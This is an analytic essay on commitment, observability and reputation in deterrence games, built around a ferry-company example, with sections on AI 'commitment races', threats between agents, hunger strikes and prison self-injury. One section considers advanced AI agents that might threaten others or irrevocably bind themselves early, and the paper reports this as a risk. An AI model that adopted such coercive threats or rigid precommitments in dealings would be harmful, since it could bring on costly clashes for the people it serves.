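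## When a commitment is missed, doubted or met by a rival one

A penalty above 3 for yielding gives an ordinary defender its full 10, but only if the challenger knows about the penalty and expects it to apply after entry. It also helps if the challenger hasn't already bound itself to enter. Even a genuine commitment can fail if any of these conditions isn't met.

### Seeing a commitment through error

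Suppose everyone knows that the defender is ordinary, and that it can commit itself by posting a large bond for a fee of 0.5. If the challenger could be certain whether there was a bond, the defender would post one, the challenger would stay out, and the defender would get 9.5. Now suppose the challenger has to rely on a clerk's report, which is right 99 percent of the time whether or not there is a bond.

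Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation of a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first in equilibria where neither player randomizes. If the defender always posts the bond, the challenger already knows this, so when the clerk reports that there is no bond, the challenger assumes the clerk is wrong and stays out. But then the defender can save the fee and get 10 by not posting the bond, so it won't post it.

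In the only equilibrium of this kind, the defender posts no bond. The challenger is sure of this, so it enters and dismisses any report of a bond as a mistake, even from a clerk who is right 99.99 percent of the time. The defender gets 4. If it did post a bond, it would pay the fee and still have to fight the challenger, which would leave it with 0.5.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomized strategies. They showed that his game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomize, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small.

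In the deterrence game, the challenger then stays out if the clerk reports a bond, and enters with probability *b* if the clerk reports none. A defender with a bond meets an entrant only when the clerk makes a mistake, so its average payoff is 9.5 − 9 × 0.01*b*. A defender without one averages 10 − 6 × 0.99*b*. The two payoffs are equal when *b* is about 0.085, and the defender gets about 9.49 either way.

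If the challenger enters after only some reports of no bond, such a report must leave it indifferent between entering and staying out. This requires defenders with and without bonds to be equally common among those reported to have none. If the defender posts a bond with probability *t*, then 0.01*t* = 0.99(1 − *t*), so *t* is 0.99. The challenger disregards more than nine in ten reports of a missing bond, but the small risk that it will act on one is enough to make the defender post a bond almost every time.

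| Accuracy of the report | How often the defender posts a bond | Entry after a report of no bond | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 8.5 percent | 9.49 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 11 percent | 9.40 |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 17 percent | 9.20 |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 33 percent | 8.60 |

Below an accuracy of about 63 percent, this equilibrium disappears and only the one without a bond remains. If the bond cost nothing, the threshold would be 60 percent, the same accuracy at which a policy of fighting became worthwhile against a challenger that could predict it. A noisy report about a bond affects the challenger just as a noisy prediction does. But the clerk reports something the defender has already done, so even a defender no one can predict can make use of the report.

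### Which equilibrium to expect

Theorists disagree about which of these equilibria players would reach. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, note that the equilibrium without randomizing is strict: each player would lose by departing from it. In the deterrence game, the defender would lose 3.5 by posting a bond and the challenger would lose 4 by staying out. In the other equilibrium, the defender does equally well with or without a bond, so it has no reason to post one exactly 99 percent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens nevertheless propose a theory of equilibrium choice in which players reach the randomized one. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, modelled players who learn or evolve, and almost all of the processes they considered led to the outcome in which moving first gives no advantage.

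Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think the puzzle rests on an unrealistic assumption. The challenger ignores the clerk's report only because it is already certain what the defender has done. In practice, a challenger nearly always has some doubt about what the defender wants or whether the defender is rational, so the report is useful.

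A little doubt about whether the defender can post a bond restores the commitment in the deterrence game. Suppose one defender in ten cannot raise the money for a bond, and the challenger doesn't know which ones. If all the others post bonds, then out of 1,000 defenders the clerk will report that 108 have none, and 99 of those reports will be right, so the challenger now does well to believe the clerk. A defender that posts a bond averages 9.41, and one that could post a bond but doesn't averages 4.06, so every defender that can post one does, with no need to randomize. This works as long as more than one defender in a hundred cannot post a bond. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit Maggi with the general result that a first mover's private information restores the value of commitment.

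Private information doesn't always help. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, only a few firms can really bind themselves, but the rest can announce the same plan at no cost, and rivals hear both kinds of announcement through the same noise. If three in four ferry companies could file a bond certificate that bound them to nothing, a challenger that saw a certificate would put the chance of a fight at no more than one in four, and would enter. A company that had really bound itself would then have to fight, so it would do better not to bind itself. Adolph and Wolfstetter find the same result when a firm faces a series of challengers. Doubt about the defender restores a commitment only if it is hard for an uncommitted defender to appear committed.

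A commitment can also be easier to sustain when a rival sees it occasionally but clearly than when the rival always sees it imperfectly. Suppose the challenger sees the harbour board's register only one time in twelve, but without error. If it sees an empty register, it can't attribute that to a clerk's mistake. If it stays out whenever it hasn't seen the register, a defender without a bond averages 10 − 6/12 = 9.5, which is no better than with one. Posting a bond for certain is therefore an equilibrium, even though the challenger usually doesn't see the register. If the challenger sees the register more than about 39 percent of the time, posting a bond for certain is the only equilibrium.

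But if looking costs the challenger 0.1, it won't look when it is sure that there is a bond, and the defender then won't post one. Here too, commitment can still work in an equilibrium where both players randomize. The defender posts the bond 97.5 percent of the time, the challenger looks one time in twelve, and the defender averages 9.5. When players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, there may be no equilibrium of this kind. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games of this type, a small cost of observing leaves everyone with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

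Real players seem to trust what they see. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varying the quality of the signal, and found no support for his result among experienced players. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, second movers tended to ignore small amounts of noise and treat the signal as true, and first movers exploited this by committing often. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also report an experiment in which players had to pay to observe. Commitment kept its value when observing was cheap and lost it when observing was expensive. A defender with a visible bond is therefore at greater risk from a challenger that never checks for it than from one that reasons as Bagwell's does.

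### Reversing a commitment in private

Even a challenger that has read the right document may wonder whether it still applies. Suppose the ferry company's contract with its manager pays him a large bonus for fighting any entrant. A rival that reads the contract can see that the manager would rather fight. But once the rival has entered, fighting would leave the owner and the manager 3 worse off in total than yielding. The bonus doesn't change this difference, because the manager receives what the owner pays. The owner can therefore offer him the bonus plus 1 to yield and still be 2 better off than if the manager had fought.

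Adolph and Wolfstetter mention managers' contracts as one way for a firm to commit to fighting entrants. They add that entrants may suspect the contracts will be renegotiated, and that incentive contracts typically don't survive renegotiation. A contract that the two parties can secretly cancel is therefore no more credible than an announcement.

The contract can deter a rival only if the rival can see it and has reason to think it will outlast the rival's entry. It might do so if changing it would cost the owner and the manager more than the 3 they stand to gain, or if they needed consent from someone who would charge more than 3. They might also fail to agree on a change. A manager who privately hates losing would want more than 3 to call off a fight, and an owner who didn't know this might offer too little. The law could help by recognising only contracts in a public register and delaying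 any change for a year. A private side letter would then be worthless to the manager, who could still claim his bonus for fighting.

Contracts can still deter challengers when a few defenders can secretly cancel them. Suppose that one defender in four is resolute, as in the usual mixture, and that all defenders sign such contracts, but a share σ of the ordinary ones can cancel theirs in secret. The chance of a fight is then 1 − 0.75σ, so the challenger stays out as long as fewer than two thirds of ordinary defenders can cancel. Defenders that can cancel get 10 when a challenger believes the contract and stays out. If a challenger enters anyway, they get 4 by cancelling, instead of the 1 they would get by fighting.

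If more than two thirds can cancel, the challenger enters and the contracts hurt only the ordinary defenders that cannot cancel, so those defenders would stop signing. The remaining contracts would then be even less likely to lead to a fight, except those signed by resolute defenders.

### When both sides commit

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The tactic is riskier if both drivers know it, because both may throw away their wheels, and then neither can swerve.

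Suppose two ferry companies want the same berth, and their payoffs are those from Slantchev's crisis between two states. A company gets 1 if it alone insists, −1 if it gives way to a rival that insists, −5 if both insist, and 0 if neither does. If neither company can commit itself, each averages −0.2, and both insist in one case in twenty-five.

Now suppose both companies can bind themselves and must decide at the same moment whether to do so. Let *x* be the chance that the other company binds itself. Binding oneself brings 1 − 6*x* on average, since it leads to a clash with a bound rival and to victory over an unbound one. Waiting brings −1 against a bound rival and −0.2 against an unbound one, or −0.2 − 0.8*x* on average. The two averages are equal when *x* is 3/13, so in the equilibrium where the companies behave alike, each binds itself about 23 percent of the time. Both average about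 −0.38, and they clash in one case in thirteen. Both are worse off than if neither could bind itself, although either would benefit from being the only one able to do so.

The danger can be much greater in bargaining, especially if attempts at commitment sometimes fail. Suppose two companies are dividing 10 and will split it evenly if neither is committed. Each can try to commit to demanding everything, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, that company takes all 10. If both succeed, the talks break down and neither gets anything.

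If its rival is committed, a company gets nothing whether or not it commits too. If the rival is not committed, success raises the company's share from 5 to 10. Trying is therefore better whether or not the rival tries, as long as *q*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is below 1 and an attempt is cheap enough. Both companies try, and the talks break down if both succeed, which happens with probability *q*². If nine attempts in ten succeed, the talks break down 81 percent of the time, and each company averages 0.95 instead of the 5 it would have had if commitment were impossible.

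If attempts to commit always succeed but cost a little, the outcome is less certain. One company may commit while the other saves the expense, in which case the first gets everything. But if neither knows which should commit, and an attempt costs 0.1, each commits 98 percent of the time and the talks nearly always fail.

Companies can avoid this if they agree on who goes first. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) describes each side as choosing between moving early, which forces the other to adapt, and moving late, which lets it adapt to the other. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) suggests who might lead when two firms choose how much to produce. Committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so if the players settle on the less risky arrangement, only the low-cost firm commits. That may work between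 firms that know each other's costs, but the two ferry companies have identical payoffs and so have no such difference to help them decide who leads.

### Committing before one knows enough

Some people who study advanced AI worry about a more general version of this problem, which they call a commitment race. It concerns agents that choose every act only by its future consequences. Such agents give in to a credible threat if giving in is now the better option, even if the other side created the threat to exploit this. They also threaten others who are likely to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other decides, even though it also wants time to think first.

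An agent effectively commits first if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own, so the effective order can differ from the order in time. An agent can therefore benefit from not knowing what its rival has committed to. In one bargaining experiment, players could commit themselves to not seeing the other side's demand. They slowly learned to do so, and who moved first in time made little difference.

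An agent that commits itself early may choose badly, even if it means to be fair. Suppose a ferry company and a bus company can split gains of 10, but the bus company can take at most 5 because it has limited room for passengers. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 5. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the ferry company gets 6.67 and the bus company gets 3.33. If each has irrevocably promised to accept no less than its share under the rule that favours it, their claims add up to 11.67 and they get nothing. The fear is that AI systems able to rewrite their own code could lock themselves into such promises long before they meet.

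The main reply is that a well-designed agent would not treat someone else's commitment as a reason to give in. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and one considers 5 each to be fair. If the other demands 6, the first can accept with a probability just below five sixths. The demand then brings the other agent slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 6, however firmly it has committed itself. The bus company could accept a demand for 6.67 just under three quarters of the time, so even an honest disagreement about fairness would usually end in a deal.

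In experiments on markets where one firm chooses its output before another, people playing the second firm often punish a leader that takes full advantage of moving first. Leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theoretical optimum.

Refusing unfair demands only some of the time still leaves an agent worse off each time it refuses. When the other side demands 6 out of 10, an agent that always accepts gets 1 less than it would from an even split, and one that accepts five times in six gets about 1.67 less on average. Refusing is worthwhile only if it makes such demands at least 40 percent less likely, so the other side must expect the refusals, whether from prediction, general knowledge or the agent's past behaviour. An agent that meets a stranger once and cannot show its policy does better to take the 4.

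Updateless agents may not escape the race to commit, though some hope they would. They choose their whole policy in advance, so they need not fear that learning something will weaken them, but that policy still depends on what they believed before learning anything about the other side. They have to decide in advance which facts about others their later acts should respond to. An agent that responds to a rival's commitment can avoid a clash, but the rival can exploit that. Whether the agent should respond depends on what it expects its rivals to be like.

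In the contest for the berth, a company does better to bind itself if it thinks there is less than a 23 percent chance that its rival has done so. If both companies put the chance at 10 percent, each expects 0.4 from binding itself and −0.28 from waiting, so both bind themselves and both lose 5. Each chose the best policy given its beliefs, and a more intelligent agent with the same beliefs would have chosen it too. Intelligent agents might notice the danger early and start from more cautious beliefs, but no one has shown that they must.

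Only an agent that others can predict may gain by settling its policy before it meets anyone. An agent they cannot predict has no reason to bind itself until someone is there to watch, so it avoids part of this race and can use the time to learn. But once two such agents meet and each has a visible way to bind itself, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, being able to see each other is enough to start a race to commit first.

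### Making one commitment depend on another

A company could try to avoid a clash by posting a bond that lapses if its rival posts one too. This is better than posting no bond, because the company still wins the berth if its rival has none. But it loses to a rival with an unconditional bond, just as it would if it had posted nothing, so each company is as tempted as before to post an unconditional bond.

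A better contract makes concessions only to a rival that has accepted the same terms. It might require the company to toss a coin for the berth if the rival has signed an identical contract, and to insist on taking it otherwise. When both sign, each averages 0. A company that instead bound itself to insist unconditionally would get −5, and one that signed nothing would get −1, so neither gains by withdrawing.

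*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments of this kind between computer programs that can read each other, and extends the idea to private information. In its example, a strong country could avoid a war by letting in inspectors to confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other side could then attack. The country can safely admit them if the other side is visibly bound not to exploit what they find. The paper proves that when commitments can depend on each other in this way, agents can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it.

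DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs are transparent, but ferry companies that no one can read could still use the simple contract for the berth, because the harbour board only has to compare two documents and enforce them. The board does have to recognise when both documents state the same rule. If it required identical text, two companies whose lawyers had worded that rule differently would both have to insist on the berth. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that commitments which look for one particular counterpart fail to cooperate with others that would have behaved identically, and they design programs to avoid this.

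## Reputation from carrying out costly threats

A bond or a contract needs an outside party, such as a harbour board, to enforce it. A defender that expects several challengers in turn can make its threat credible without an enforcer by fighting the first one that enters while the others watch. Later challengers will have seen how it responds to entry, which is the part of its policy that matters most to them.

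Fighting leaves the defender 3 worse off than yielding, but the defender gains 6 for each later challenger that the fight deters. Fighting is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of deterring one later challenger. It is harder to explain why a fight would deter anyone.

### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) describes a chain with branches in twenty towns that faces one potential competitor in each, one after another. Suppose the ferry company has twenty routes, with the deterrence game's payoffs on each. Every rival sees what happened on the earlier routes, and everyone knows that the company is ordinary.

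On the twentieth route the company has no later rival to deter, so it yields, and the rival enters. On the nineteenth, a fight would cost 3 and could not change what happens on the twentieth, so the company yields there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier route, so every rival enters and the company ends up with 80. If it could deter the rest by fighting the first three, it would have 173.

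The company's past actions play no part in the argument. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, a rival that had watched the company fight every earlier entrant would still have to expect it to yield to the next. Selten found that hard to accept. He thought it more plausible that the company would fight early on and yield only near the end, and he concluded that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. According to Kamiński (2017), this and similar games led to criticism of backward induction, and experiments supported that criticism.

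Rosenthal proposed in 1981 that a player in such a game should treat it as a decision problem, assigning a probability to every later choice and acting on those probabilities. A company that thinks a fight would probably scare off the next rival has a good reason to fight. But this approach has the company guess how rivals will react and doesn't explain why they should react at all, which was the original puzzle.

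### A one percent doubt

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept Selten's game and his rational players but made the challengers uncertain about the defender, allowing a small chance that it prefers to fight. Milgrom and Roberts, working independently, allowed a small chance that it fights automatically. In either model, suppose that one defender in a hundred always fights and that challengers know this proportion.

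A challenger enters only if it thinks a fight is less likely than not. Suppose it expects 400 out of 1,000 defenders with a given record to fight, including the 10 that always do. If the defender does fight, it must be one of the 400, so the chance that it always fights rises from 1 percent to 2.5. In general, if π is the chance that the defender always fights and *f* is the chance of a fight from any cause, then after a fight

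π′ = π / *f*.

Since *f* is below one half whenever a challenger enters, each fight more than doubles π. Starting from 1 percent, six fights take it above 64 percent. The next challenger then thinks a fight is more likely than not, whatever it thinks of the other defenders, and stays out. So a defender that fights every challenger that enters faces at most six, however many potential challengers there are.

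Fighting six times brings 18 less than yielding six times, and deterring three challengers makes up the difference. Always fighting is therefore certain to bring more than always yielding if there are more than nine challengers. With twenty challengers, it brings a total of at least 146.

| Chance that the defender always fights | Most challengers that can enter | Challengers needed before always fighting is sure to beat always yielding |
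|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 | 5 |
| 1 percent | 6 | 10 |
| 0.1 percent | 9 | 14 |
| One in a million | 19 | 29 |

Milgrom and Roberts derive a similar bound for their own model. The bound grows slowly, since making the always-fighting type ten times rarer adds only three or four fights. Even a weak signal can therefore help the defender. Any act that doubles the probability challengers initially assign to that type lowers the bound by one fight, and avoiding a fight is worth 9.

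Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general theorem based on this idea in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If others think there is some chance, however small, that a long-lived player always follows the single policy it would most like to commit to, then the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is above a certain bound. As the player becomes more patient, that bound approaches the payoff it would get from a real commitment.

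### Why the early challengers stay away

Six fights is the worst case. Kreps and Wilson analyzed the case where rivals also understand that an ordinary company has a reason to imitate a resolute one. With the deterrence game's payoffs, a rival then stays out if the probability that the company is resolute exceeds (½)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of rivals still to come, including itself. If that probability is 1 percent, rivals stay out while seven or more remain.

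The first fourteen of the twenty rivals therefore stay away, even though the company has never fought anyone. The fifteenth enters, and an ordinary company fights it about 31 percent of the time. If the company yields, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the last five rivals also enter. If it fights, the chance that it is resolute rises to one in 32, and the next rival enters half the time. An ordinary company averages 164 over the twenty routes, about twice what it got when everyone was sure of its type.

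The fourteen rivals that stay out still put the chance that the company is resolute at 1 percent. They stay out because even an ordinary company would probably fight to deter the many rivals that come later. When one defender in four is resolute, as in the usual mixture, a single challenger enters, but a challenger stays out if two later ones are watching.

Fighting an early entrant is the company's best choice at the time, because later rivals respond to what they have seen. The company therefore doesn't need unusual resolve or a policy fixed in advance to fight.

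A resolute company earns less when ordinary companies imitate it. It gets about 22 on average from its last six rivals, but would get 60 if they could recognise it as resolute. They test it because most companies that have carried out every threat so far are ordinary ones waiting for a good moment to stop.

A defender can have reason to fight even when every challenger knows what it wants, if it doubts that they all know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two challengers who both know that the defender is ordinary, but the defender isn't sure that the second one knows. If it fights the first and the second is uninformed, the second will stay away. A fight costs 0.2 and a deterred challenger is worth 1, so the defender should fight if it has a half chance of deterring the second. The first challenger foresees this and stays out. Selten's argument requires everyone to know the defender's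 payoffs, to know that everyone else knows them, and so on without end, which is a strong assumption to make about ferry operators.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged a weakness in their solution. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome in a long game by choosing the right small doubt, and game theory provides no rule for choosing one. If rivals believe there is a 1 percent chance that the company always fights, the result is deterrence. If they instead believe there is a 1 percent chance of some other eccentricity, the company might do better to imitate that. The solution is most convincing where the suspicion is natural, such as when rivals wonder whether an established firm enjoys a fare war. Kreps and Wilson also acknowledged that yielding once destroys a reputation in their model, and they thought this fragility was a large part of reputation's power.

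Official studies in the United States and Britain early in the twentieth century found many cases of established shipping lines undercutting newcomers with what the trade called "fighting ships". Milgrom and Roberts cite these studies, but concede that it is difficult to tell whether any of the price cutting was meant to deter future entrants. They add that where the threat works, it will rarely have to be carried out, so there will be few cases to study.

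### What wears a reputation out

The last few rivals are hard to deter if they know how many are left, because the company has less reason to fight when few remain. If nobody knows which encounter will be the last, rivals cannot reason backward from it. Even a company that everyone knows to be ordinary can then deter them, because they may all expect a fight for as long as it has never yielded. But an indefinite future does not make deterrence likely. Milgrom and Roberts show that the endless game also has uncountably many other equilibria, including one in which every rival enters and the company never fights.

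Building a reputation also isn't worthwhile if the company puts too little weight on future encounters. Suppose it values each encounter at a fraction δ of the one before, because it is impatient or might close down. If δ is below one third, fighting isn't worthwhile even if a single fight would deter everyone afterwards. The guarantee requires a higher δ to be useful. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general formula, which in the deterrence game guarantees an average of at least 10δ⁶ + (1 − δ⁶) per encounter. That is 9.47 when δ is 0.99 and 5.78 when it is 0.9. When δ is below about 0.83, the guaranteed average is less than the 4 the company would get by always yielding.

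Fighting can also make a player less likely to survive long enough to benefit from its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' own acts affect the chance that play ends permanently, and finds that reputation can then be useless even to a patient player whose acts are all visible. This could happen to the ferry company. If each fare war had a one in ten chance of bankrupting it, six fights followed by fourteen quiet routes would earn it 79 on average, slightly less than the 80 it could earn by yielding every time.

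Rivals may also have only unreliable reports of the company's conduct. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a player whose conduct is observed imperfectly cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if others knew the player's type.

Suppose a few challengers always enter, and later rivals hear rumours of the company's response that are wrong one time in ten. The rivals are 90 percent sure that the company is resolute, and they expect even an ordinary one to fight. They will then dismiss a rumour of yielding as an error, so an ordinary company can yield, save 3 and lose nothing. Rivals who realise this have to take the rumours seriously. If they expected an ordinary company to yield every time, one rumour of yielding would reduce their confidence from 90 percent to 50. An ordinary company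 is therefore tempted to yield whenever its reputation is strong, and over a long enough period the rumours reveal that it is ordinary. The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen, and a patient company may do well for years beforehand, so the theorem doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee.

Promises have a further difficulty, because people who doubt a promise leave without testing it. Levine and Fudenberg note that their theorem needs changing when players move in turn, since two different policies may then look the same. A rival that doubts the company's threat will test it by entering. A rival that stays out doesn't learn whether the company would have fought, but this does no harm, since the company wanted it to stay out. A driver who leaves the hitchhiker in the desert doesn't learn whether he would have paid, and this keeps the hitchhiker from earning a reputation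 for paying. If drivers stop only when the chance of payment is at least one in five, and they expect only one man in a hundred to pay, an honest man who gets stranded every year will never have the chance to prove them wrong.

### Opponents who come back

Each challenger so far has had only one decision to make, so none had a reason to endure a fight for a later benefit. Some may still test the defender. Milgrom and Roberts find that challengers are more likely to do so early if they think some defenders always yield, and that a challenger that does so will have little to lose.

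A challenger that keeps coming back is more dangerous if it might be determined, meaning that it would rather face a fight than stay out. Kreps and Wilson show that each side then has a reputation to protect. An ordinary challenger keeps entering, hoping to seem determined, while an ordinary defender keeps fighting, hoping to seem resolute, and both take losses until one gives in.

Their solution is simplest when the encounters follow in very rapid succession. With the deterrence game's payoffs, the sides are evenly matched if the chance that the challenger is determined equals the square root of the chance that the defender is resolute. If the defender has a 1 percent chance of being resolute, the sides are evenly matched when the challenger has a 10 percent chance of being determined. If the challenger's chance is only 5 percent, an ordinary challenger gives up at the outset about half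 the time, and an ordinary defender averages 7 per encounter. If it is 10 percent or more, the ordinary defender averages 4, the same as if it had yielded from the start.

*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that a sufficiently patient player facing a single opponent can get nearly the best payoff that commitment could give it, but that several long-lived opponents can severely limit its ability to build a reputation.

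### Punishing rocks

Perhaps a challenger should refuse to respond to threats at all. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted online, quotes and disputes a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for something like this. He adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma, and both players get −100 if either chooses it. The players can read each other's source code or have track records of doing what they say. One player can then threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect itself.

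Yudkowsky observes that nobody would have a reason to make this threat to a rock, because it is worth making only to someone who might give in. So a rational agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers but not from being able to respond to threats, and it should behave like a rock wherever it would otherwise do worse than one. He allows one exception, for an opponent that specifically wants to punish certain ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

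In the deterrence game, the rock is a challenger that always enters. If it meets an ordinary defender once, with nobody watching, the defender yields and the rock gets 4, while a challenger that stays out because of the threat gets 0.

The questioner replies that he would have a good reason to nuke a rock, because he has other victims and wants them to keep thinking that surrender is their best option. If he spared rocks, the others would turn themselves into rocks, so he accepts the loss from nuking one now and then.

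The ferry company could reason in the same way. Suppose that five of its twenty rivals are rocks, and that the other fifteen will stay out only as long as it fights every entrant. The company gets 5 × 1 + 15 × 10 = 155 if it fights the rocks, compared with 80 if it spares them and everyone then enters. Fighting is still better with up to thirteen rocks, and each rock gets −4, which is worse than staying out. With fourteen or more, the company does better to yield, and all twenty rivals get 4. Refusing to respond to threats therefore works well for rivals who can all do it together, but a rival that does it alone will probably be worse off.

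The two sides have different situations in mind. Yudkowsky's argument fits a threatener that deals with each target separately and can tell which of them are rocks. The reply holds only if there is an audience whose behaviour depends on what happens to the rock. The audience might be unable to tell a rock from anyone else, so that sparing one looks like abandoning the threat, or it might recognise the rock and be able to copy it. If later rivals can recognise a rock but can't copy it, the company loses 3 by fighting the rock and gains nothing. The reply also requires uncertainty about when the encounters will end or about the threatener. Without either, Selten's argument applies to punishing rocks just as it does to fighting anyone else.

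Yudkowsky's exception covers a threatener of this sort, but his wording suggests a peculiar grudge against certain kinds of mind. The company in the example fights rocks because it gains 6 from each rival that stays away, not because it has a grudge. Any defender with enough challengers has the same motive.

A threatener that punishes everyone who resists is itself behaving like a rock. According to a comment under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a target and a threatener seem to face the same choice of whether to let their own strategy depend on the other's. The rock argument doesn't establish which of them should adapt, so agents that can predict each other are back in the race to commit first. A challenger that no one can predict has to keep entering, at a loss of 4 each time, until the defender believes it is a rock.

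## Self-injury, hunger strikes and visible emotions

In the cases so far, a challenger that means to ignore threats could show it only by continuing to enter and bearing the losses. Parfit describes a quicker way in a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner call the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children unless he gets the gold from the safe within five minutes. Even if the owner hands it over, the robber might kill the family to keep them from describing his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

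The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling and inviting the robber to kill the children he loves. When the robber tortures him, the owner says that it is agony and asks him to go on. No threat will now make the owner open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who is in no state to note his car's number.

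The robber has to see that the owner has changed, believe that he isn't acting, and expect the effect to last the few minutes until the police come. He doesn't need to know anything about the owner's character. If the owner had taken the drug in secret and shown no symptoms, the robber would have kept threatening a man who could no longer respond sensibly.

An owner who knew the trick could fake it by swallowing water and staggering about. In Parfit's story, torture is a check on this, because a man who was pretending would probably give in. A robber who still had doubts might shoot a child to settle them.

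The owner may hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but a drug without this risk would protect him just as well. The drug acts as a commitment because it visibly changes how the owner is disposed to respond, and this change deters the robber.

### Injury as evidence of fearlessness

The sociologist Diego Gambetta has studied prisoners who harm themselves, and in some cases the pain itself seems to persuade others. According to *How Criminals Communicate*, a blog post on his book, Gambetta argues that prisoners need to show they would defend themselves violently, or others will pick on them. A prisoner who is outnumbered and would probably lose a fight may injure himself instead, to show that he is fearless and a little crazy. Much self-injury in prison comes from distress rather than strategy, so Gambetta's account can apply to only some of it.

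Self-injury is a sunk cost that shows a prisoner's type. Suppose an injury is as bad as losing 4 for a prisoner who hardly fears pain, and as bad as losing 8 for anyone else. With the deterrence game's payoffs, a fearless prisoner who injures himself and is then left alone ends up with 6, compared with 1 if he had fought. An ordinary prisoner who copied him would end up with 2, which is less than the 4 he can get by yielding, so only the fearless prisoner gains from injuring himself.

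An injury can also defeat its own purpose by weakening the defender. The resolute defender prefers fighting to yielding by only 1, so he would yield if the injury made fighting 2 worse for him. Attackers who understood this would have less to fear from him. They might also read the injury as a sign of despair, which would do little to deter them.

Criminals who want to be trusted have a much less harmful method. The same blog post describes them giving each other incriminating information, so that each could ruin the other. Neither is harmed while both stay loyal. The outnumbered prisoner has no such arrangement with the people who threaten him.

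### Hunger strikes

Hunger strikers also harm themselves to influence others, and the record of their outcomes is much longer. Biggs, in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, counts six Irish Republicans who died and an estimated 10,000 or more other strikers. In the vast majority of cases, either the prisoner or the authorities backed down. Connell, in *History Ireland*, counts at least seven deaths between 1913 and 1922, and more from later complications. By either count, fewer than one striker in a thousand died as a direct result.

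Whether the government or the prisoners backed down depended on the period. According to Connell, almost all the hundreds of prisoners who went on hunger strike between late 1917 and early 1920 won concessions, and often release. Century Ireland quotes the diary of one of them, who wrote, "you will find they will climb down". In April 1920 a mass strike at Mountjoy Jail won political status within two weeks. The government later withdrew it, and when prisoners in Cork began another strike that August, ministers decided to risk deaths rather than concede. Three of the twelve prisoners who persisted died, and the other nine ended their fast in November without success.

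A death rate of one in four is far higher than the overall rate of one in a thousand. The overall rate is low mainly because somebody often gave way, so it is a poor guide to the danger of a hunger strike against a government that has decided not to give way.

Studies covering more countries suggest that hunger strikes often work. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) used news reports from 1906 to 2004 and found that hunger strikes were typically small, brief and relatively successful. *Achieving justice by starvation*, a thesis also based on media reports, found that coalition governments were more willing to make concessions and that states learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Newspapers probably miss many strikes that prisoners abandon after a day or two, so the true success rate may be lower than these data suggest.

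### A cost that mounts by the day

A hunger strike is a threat as well as a signal, because the striker's worst suffering still lies ahead and the authorities can prevent it by conceding. They may also want to prevent it for their own sake, since a death could turn the public against them. A self-inflicted injury, by contrast, has already happened by the time anyone can respond, and conceding does not undo it.

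A hunger striker can also stop, so it is easy to start a strike as a bluff. The first day is therefore weak evidence of commitment, but the evidence gets stronger each day as some bluffers give up. Suppose that one striker in four would hold out to the end, and that a tenth of the remaining bluffers quit each day. After eleven days, most of the people still fasting would be those who would hold out to the end.

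The ferry company could do something similar by spending 0.5 on fireworks every night until its rival abandons its plans. Success is worth 6 to an ordinary company, so it should pay for another night only if the chance that the rival gives up that night is above one in twelve. Success is worth 9 to a resolute company, so it will continue if the chance is above one in eighteen. If the chance is between those two figures, only a resolute company continues. If the rival gives up on the third night, the company has spent 1.5, whereas a single display would have had to cost 6 to rule out imitation entirely.

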